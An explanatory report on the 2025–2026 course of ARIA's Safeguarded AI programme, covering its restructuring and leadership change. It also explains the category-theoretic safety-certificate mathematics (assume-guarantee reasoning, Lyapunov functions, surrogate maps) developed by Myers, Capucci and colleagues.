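ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway. When Dalrymple mentioned that the competition would probably end with no winner, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop it immediately.

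The tooling area grew instead. Dalrymple now wanted a toolkit for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as the controllers of physical systems. The leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose internal connections increasingly run over the internet.

Baez's post of 20 November 2025 describes a much sharper change for the theorists. About 60 people were meeting in Edinburgh that week. According to Baez, all but a few teams had recently been "cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted. The main project would concentrate on three things:

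- the "categorical core", software for programming with concepts from category theory, which Baez thought Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build
- DOTS
- example applications, including coloured Petri nets (nets whose tokens carry data), which Master would build

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were also to write a long document on how everything fits together. According to this account, Myers no longer had to merge every team's work, because DOTS had become one of the programme's main components and other formalisms could be added to it as examples, one at a time.

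Baez apologised in the post for any errors and said that he had not spoken to enough of the people involved. ARIA's public list gives a different impression. In August 2026 ARIA had 15 theory projects marked as active and seven as closed:

| Subject | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems theory and its logic | Myers; Capucci | none |
| Probability | Staton; Sobociński | Kammar; Zanasi |
| Certificates and verification | Abate; Giacobbe; Calinescu | none |
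| Petri nets and other processes | Hadzihasanovic; Kavvos | Yoshida |
| Types and programming | Rajani and Orchard | Master and Mihejevs |
| Other subjects | Bonchi; Corfield; Gambino; Komendantskaya and Atkey; Rosas | Gogioso; Kosoy; Silva |

ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed most of them as active in September 2026. ARIA was already using the same labels on 6 November 2025, so they cannot be a response to Baez's post. The first phase was due to end in September 2025, and the seven closed projects may simply have finished then.

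Baez may be right that most teams had left the main project, but ARIA's list neither confirms nor refutes this, because a grant's status does not show whether a team's members are still contributing. For example, Baez named Master among the people building the applications, although ARIA had closed the Glasgow project. Publications do not show who is contributing either, because ARIA-funded papers appear to come from both active and closed projects. ARIA partly funded *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026), a paper from Bonchi's group, whose project is active. *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026), which came out in November, also acknowledges a Safeguarded AI grant, called Qbs4Safety. The name suggests Kammar's quasi-Borel project, which ARIA had listed as closed for a year.

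### A new director and a second thesis

By the end of April 2026 Dalrymple had become Technical Advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had taken over as Programme Director. Dalrymple had served almost three years, which is close to the usual term for a director, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). When ARIA announced the handover, it said that the TA1 teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change. This assurance was about the change of director, so we cannot infer from it whether the teams' roles had changed the previous autumn.

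Ammann's second programme thesis followed in May. ARIA used it to move the £18 million from machine learning to tooling and to renumber applications from TA3 to TA2. ARIA also acknowledged that countries were now less likely to agree in time on the "gatekeeper" arrangement, under which powerful AI would act only through a system that checks its proofs. The programme's new emphasis was on making society more resilient.

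For TA1.1, the thesis keeps Dalrymple's aim of a single framework for many modelling languages, which it calls a "common substrate". The substrate should handle continuous and even infinite-dimensional state spaces, and deterministic, random or non-deterministic dynamics. It should also handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. The coin and the unpredictable pick combine these two kinds, so the theory's remit now includes the problem of putting them in parallel.

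This is at least as ambitious as the 2024 call, though fewer teams were working on it together, if Baez was right. The thesis relies on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" without naming DOTS, although its reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers. Corfield, however, puts DOTS "at the centre of our approach". His slides are dated 3 February 2025 but cite a paper from October 2025, so he probably gave the talk in February 2026, after the change of plan.

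The programme's applied work turned first to cybersecurity. ARIA thought the need was urgent because AI was making attacks easier. It was also encouraged by HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified software had withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. Formally verifying large systems used to take too much human effort, and ARIA hopes that AI will make it practical. It has given £22 million to eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but let existing projects finish.

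The change gives Myers's team a less immediate set of users. DOTS should be most useful for world models that combine physics, chance and human decisions, such as a model of a power grid. Many proofs about software need much less of this. The thesis also describes TA1 as a long-term bet and TA2 as a way to apply what is already possible, so the first applications probably do not depend on DOTS. ARIA still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

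### Should category theorists work on AI?

Baez followed this work but chose not to take part. In February 2025 he wrote that he avoided AI because he disliked hot topics and because it was mainly making "rich and powerful people richer and more powerful". He was glad that Britain was funding safeguarded AI rather than just AI, and thought that good mathematicians would improve its chances. But he was pessimistic because safety seemed to be losing out to the race to develop AI quickly.

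Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, explained that his team used some of his mathematics of open systems to model epidemics, and that the same mathematics had helped to inspire DOTS. He thought mathematicians could try to steer powerful applied mathematics towards good uses, avoid it if the possible harm was too great, or develop it and let history decide. He rejected the last option as an evasion of responsibility and was undecided between the other two.

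Capucci replied in the comments that the programme was really doing "next-gen control theory", which could make processes such as balancing an electricity grid more efficient. He accepted that people might misuse the results, but he thought category theory was too abstract for anyone to rule out harmful uses in advance. He also thought that withdrawing from applications would waste the privilege and resources society has given mathematicians. He preferred to encourage good applications and be politically active.

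Dalrymple's later plans for the toolkit are relevant to Baez's worry about reuse. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple hoped that frontier AI companies would use the open-source tools to train models to be better at formal reasoning. Proof checkers suit this training because they are much harder to fool than test cases. But the training would also make the models more capable in general, and the companies would decide how to use them.

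Corfield, whom ARIA was funding, gave a favourable account of working on the programme in the comments on Baez's February post. The mathematician Tom Leinster had asked what working with ARIA was like, and said he was suspicious of its management jargon and apparent links to the military and intelligence world. Corfield answered that it had largely been "great fun" to discuss practical and theoretical ideas with so many people who think in terms of categories. He had learned a lot from them and still had time for his own work on the philosopher Charles Peirce. He had seen nothing to make him suspicious, and thought the programme's goal was very ambitious and worthy.

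## Safety certificates and the state of the deliverables, 2025 to December 2026

On 13 May 2025, two weeks before the DOTS paper came out, Myers gave a talk about proving systems safe, the part of ARIA's brief that had been entirely new to the framework. In *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*, Myers (2025) set out to build modules in which both the systems and their interactions come with certificates. Assume-guarantee reasoning dates from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli.

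### Certifying one part at a time

Few components are safe no matter what their neighbours do. An engineer using assume-guarantee reasoning therefore states an assumption about a component's inputs and proves that, while the assumption holds, the component stays in its safe states and its outputs meet a stated guarantee. Whoever connects the components has to show that their guarantees imply each other's assumptions.

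Suppose two rooms share a wall, and every minute each room's temperature becomes the average of the two. A room is safe at 30 degrees or below. If a room is safe and its neighbour is at most 30 degrees, the average is at most 30, so the room stays safe. The assumption for each room is that its neighbour is at most 30 degrees, and the guarantee is that the room itself is at most 30 degrees, so the guarantees imply the assumptions.

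The argument isn't circular, even though each room's safety depends on the other's, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If both rooms are safe now, each sends the other a safe temperature, so both will be safe in a minute. The same reasoning applies to every following minute, so both rooms stay safe if they start safe.

The method can also fail to certify a safe system. If one room held equipment certified only for neighbours below 25 degrees, the other room's guarantee of 30 degrees would not be enough, and someone would have to prove a tighter one, even if that room never got above 20.

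Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, turned this method into a module of systems. For a Moore machine with update u and readout r, let φ be the property of being a safe state, α the assumption on inputs and γ the guarantee on outputs. The machine is certified if, for every state s and input i,

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(i, s))

φ(s) implies γ(r(s))

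These conditions have almost the same form as the machine. The update turns a state and an input into the next state, and the first condition turns facts about a state and an input into a fact about the next state. So a certified machine is itself a Moore machine, built from sets that each carry a property. An interaction can be certified in the same way. The guarantees of the parts must imply the guarantee of the whole and, together with the assumption about outside inputs, must imply the assumption of every part.

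Two proof rules follow. Under the first, COMP, certified parts joined by a certified interaction form a certified whole. The second, SUBST, uses maps of systems. If σ maps a detailed machine to a simpler one, and φ certifies the simpler one, then the property "φ holds of σ(s)" certifies the detailed one. On the Category Theory Zulip (2026), an online forum, Corfield likewise described maps out of a system as the way to get coarse-grainings and safety guarantees.

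### The general theorem and its limits

Capucci and Myers wanted both rules for many kinds of system at once, so they worked with tangencies, the choices of spaces, inputs and changes of state that define each kind. Above one tangency they placed a second, in which the spaces also carry properties. Forgetting the properties must give back the original tangency, and properties must pull back along maps, as in SUBST. A rule compatible with pulling back must also turn each property of states into a property of changes.

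Their main theorem is that, under these conditions, the certified machines form a module above the module of ordinary machines, and properties still pull back along maps. Both proof rules therefore hold for any new kind of system whose tangency meets the conditions.

When a change is just the next state, the obvious rule is that the change is safe if that state is safe. The rule is less obvious when a change is a probability distribution. Requiring every possible outcome to be safe would rule out most real machines. Allowing a 1% risk at each step does not work either, because the risk grows to about 63% after 100 independent steps. Capucci and Myers verify their conditions in detail only for deterministic machines. Partially observable Markov decision processes are first on their list of examples to develop.

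Capucci and Myers next hope to cover supermartingales, the certificates that Giacobbe's team studies, and to use them for "ω-regular" properties of whole histories, such as "every alarm eventually gets a response". The usual method is to attach a small automaton that tracks the property and then look for a certificate for the combined system. This extension matters a great deal for the programme because the typical certificate in Dalrymple's thesis gives a range for a probability, and the April 2026 theorem does not yet produce such certificates.

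### Lyapunov functions

The paper goes further with differential equations. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and that falls as the system settles. An engineer can use this function to prove stability without solving the equations. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) had already begun a general categorical theory of Lyapunov functions and related functions, such as barrier functions, which are used to show that a system never leaves a safe region. Capucci and Myers concentrated on how to combine these functions when systems are connected. Fairbanks, a member of Myers's team, had suggested the problem.

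A connected system receives inputs that may keep disturbing it. Eduardo Sontag's notion of input-to-state stability allows for this. Roughly, the system ends up within a distance of equilibrium that depends on the size of the largest input, and it returns to equilibrium if the inputs die away. By a known theorem, an equilibrium has the local form of this property exactly when some Lyapunov function φ satisfies

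rate of change of φ(x) ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x))

for every state x and input a. Here α and κ are zero at zero, α is positive elsewhere, and κ is strictly increasing. The inequality works like an assume-guarantee condition with numbers in place of true and false: α(a) measures the disturbance coming in, and φ measures how far the system is from equilibrium.

Capucci and Myers combine these certificates by attaching a function called the slack to each interaction. The assumption about outside inputs, plus the slack applied to the parts' guarantees, must be at least as large as the parts' assumptions. Slacks add up when interactions compose. The whole system is stable if its assumption depends only on outside inputs and its total slack λ is small enough that r − λ(r) still increases from zero without limit. The result covers systems whose states lie in an open region of ordinary n-dimensional space,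 with a chosen equilibrium and sufficiently smooth equations.

The general theorem does not apply here, so they built this module directly. One obstacle is that a function can be larger than another while falling faster, so comparing their values does not show how their rates of change compare. Another is that the general construction does not allow for slack.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows what the slack condition does. Take two systems with inputs u and v:

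x′ = −x + u

y′ = −y + v

The rate of change of x² is −2x² + 2xu. Since 2xu ≤ x² + u², this rate is at most −x² + u². In the same way, the rate of change of y² is at most −y² + v². So x² and y² certify the two systems separately. If u = y/2 and v = x/2, adding the bounds gives

rate of change of x² + y² ≤ −x² + y²/4 − y² + x²/4 = −¾(x² + y²)

The connection uses a quarter of the available decrease, so the slack is λ(r) = r/4. The remaining three quarters are enough to prove that the joined system settles. The table compares this connection with three others.

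| Connection | Slack, as a multiple of x² + y² | Decrease left over | Joined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = y/2, v = x/2 | ¼ | ¾ | settles |
| u = 2y, v = 2x | 4 | −3 | unstable |
| u = 2y, v = −2x | 4 | −3 | settles |
| u = 0, v = 2x | 4 | −3 | settles |

In the second row, if x and y start out equal and positive, both equations become x′ = x and both quantities grow exponentially. Each part still has a valid certificate, so local certificates alone do not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

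In the third row, the system spirals in to zero, but the bounds contain only the squares of the inputs, which are the same for 2x and −2x. No weighting of the two certificates fixes this. An engineer would need certificates that record the direction of the influence, or one certificate for the whole system.

The fourth row needs only a better certificate. With 8x² + y² in place of x² + y², the rate of change is at most −4x² − y², which is at most −½(8x² + y²). Sontag had shown that input-to-state stable systems remain stable when one feeds into the next, and Capucci and Myers recover this case, provided a check shows that there is enough slack. The engineer, or the AI system in Dalrymple's plan, must still find certificates that pass the check.

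Other facts about long-run behaviour are harder to assemble from the parts. In a January 2026 post on the Topos Institute blog, Tony Wehbe considered two quantities between 0 and 1 that do not interact. Each rises to 1 unless it starts at 0. The states in which at least one quantity equals 1 form an attractor of the pair (a set of states that draws in all nearby ones). This attractor is a union of two sets, each the product of an attractor of the first system and an attractor of the second. It is not itself such a product, so listing all the products would miss it. Wehbe notes that in discrete time even unions of products may not give every attractor.

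### A logic for certificates

The certificates above have fixed forms, such as "the system stays in its safe states". Users will want to state other properties, so Myers's collaborators have been trying to bring a whole logic into DOTS. In *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, a talk at Topos's Oxford office on 27 August, Nachmany (2026) explained how to turn a regular hyperdoctrine into a systems theory and connected it to systems with certificates.

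In this setting, each variable for a Moore machine stands for a state, an input or an output. The hyperdoctrine assigns to each list of variables the statements one can make about them. Nachmany's slides show a machine whose states are a researcher's activities, such as drinking coffee. Nachmany asks whether some state x satisfies z(x) = x, meaning that the input z leaves x unchanged. Anyone can answer by looking at the diagram, but the aim is to express the question inside the theory so that the answer comes with a formal certificate.

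Regular logic can express the assume-guarantee conditions for Moore machines, which need only "and" and an implication between two statements. It cannot express "the valve is shut or the pump is off", which needs "or", or "some valve setting is safe in every state", which needs a "for all" inside a "there exists". José Siqueira proved the theorem behind the regular case in *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines*, and Nachmany reported that Siqueira was working on stronger logics.

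Nachmany's other, more basic next steps include explaining what happens to the types when a systems theory maps into the logical one. Another is to work through certificates for specific Moore machines and prove that each holds formally if and only if the machine really has the property. Without such a proof, a machine could pass the formal check and still lack the property its users care about. The slides also list a full written explanation as a next step.

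### The model and the world

A valid certificate of any of these kinds still does not protect against what the model leaves out. SUBST reduces this problem by letting engineers prove a property of a simple surrogate and carry it over to a more detailed model. The proof then rests on the detailed model's assumptions, which are presumably closer to the truth.

However, SUBST transfers only what the surrogate describes. Suppose the detailed model is x′ = −x and z′ = z, and the surrogate keeps only x. In the surrogate, x converges to 0, but in the detailed model z grows exponentially. For stability, Capucci and Myers rule this out by requiring that only the equilibrium of the detailed model maps to the equilibrium of the surrogate. Safety properties have no such requirement, so a proof that x stays below 10 transfers correctly but gives no information about z.

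SUBST also requires an exact map, but a surrogate built for speed usually only approximates the detailed model. Capucci and Myers do not discuss inexact surrogates, but their framework seems to allow a partial solution. The surrogate could have an extra input d for the difference between the two models, as in x′ = −x + d. If d stays between −0.1 and 0.1, x ends up within 0.1 of zero. The detailed model would then map exactly to the surrogate, as long as the detailed model's inputs and outputs determine d and the two models agree at the equilibrium. The certificate would state the bound on d as an assumption, which someone would have to prove.

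The real system is not a mathematical object, so no map of systems connects the detailed model to it. That link depends on measurement. Explicit assumptions could help by giving the operators in Dalrymple's plan a specific number to monitor, but the operators could still act too late or fail to measure what goes wrong. The theory cannot remove the part of the argument that must be taken on trust, but it can make that part smaller and easier to inspect.

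### Progress on the five aims

Formal verification has advanced the most. The project has a published method for combining certificates, worked out for deterministic machines and for the stability of differential equations. The method is still theoretical. Capucci and Myers describe their subject as abstract algebra and leave practical implementations to future work.

For model surrogacy, SUBST gives the basic rule for moving a proof from a surrogate to a detailed model. The aim was specifically about hybrid systems, though, and the paper treats stepwise and continuous systems with separate constructions that it doesn't combine. Suppose x′ = −x, but x triples once every unit of time. Between jumps x shrinks by a factor of about 2.72, so over each cycle it grows by about 10%. x² is a valid Lyapunov function for the smooth part, but it wrongly suggests that the whole system is stable. A hybrid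 theory would have to compare the smooth decrease with the increase at the jumps, and do the same for the map to the surrogate.

DOTS supplies the mathematics for designing explainable world models, and the published papers illustrate it with small examples such as counters and epidemic models. The stakeholders and domain experts in ARIA's summary would need software. The Topos Institute has a modelling tool, CatColab, which reached version 0.4 in January 2026. However, ARIA funds CatColab under TA1.2, the part of the programme for implementing the theory, so it should not count as output of Myers's grant, although the two projects share people and ideas.

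The same distinction applies to data formats. CatColab uses structures closely related to double categories to specify what each type of model contains. In *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026) proposed extending CatColab to general differential equations, which did not fit its existing approach. In the simplest version, a model is a set of variables and a list of contributions, each adding a term to one variable's rate of change. The rabbit–fox model has two variables and four contributions, for births and deaths in each species. A program could save this list and compare two versions entry by entry, which is close to what participants at the 2024 Oxford meeting wanted from "models as data". But Patterson's document is a design proposal and describes CatColab's data layer as "yet-to-be developed". The papers from Myers's grant do not specify a file format.

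Adoption by other teams is harder to judge. The April 2026 paper is a collaboration between two TA1.1 projects, since ARIA supported Capucci and Myers under separate grants. Patterson cites DOTS and credits Myers with inspiring a way to translate other models into differential equations. Myers had developed that method from ideas of Robert Atkey, who works on another TA1.1 project. Capucci and Myers thank Giacobbe for discussions and hope to bring supermartingales into their framework, though Myers's team would then be adopting another team's work.

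Topos Institute's *Oxford Seminar* lists six talks by Myers between January 2025 and May 2026 and one by Giacobbe, and the series was still running in late November 2026. These talks do not show that other teams use DOTS. So far, its clearest users are Topos researchers and their close collaborators.

New users also face foundations that are still developing. In July 2026 Lambert and colleagues constructed translations in both directions between their new functors and the modules of the DOTS paper, but could only conjecture that these translations undo each other.

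Myers and others were to write a long document that would make the theory easier to adopt. Baez described it on Azimuth as a 300-page "thesis" due by September 2026. No public version had been found by early December 2026.
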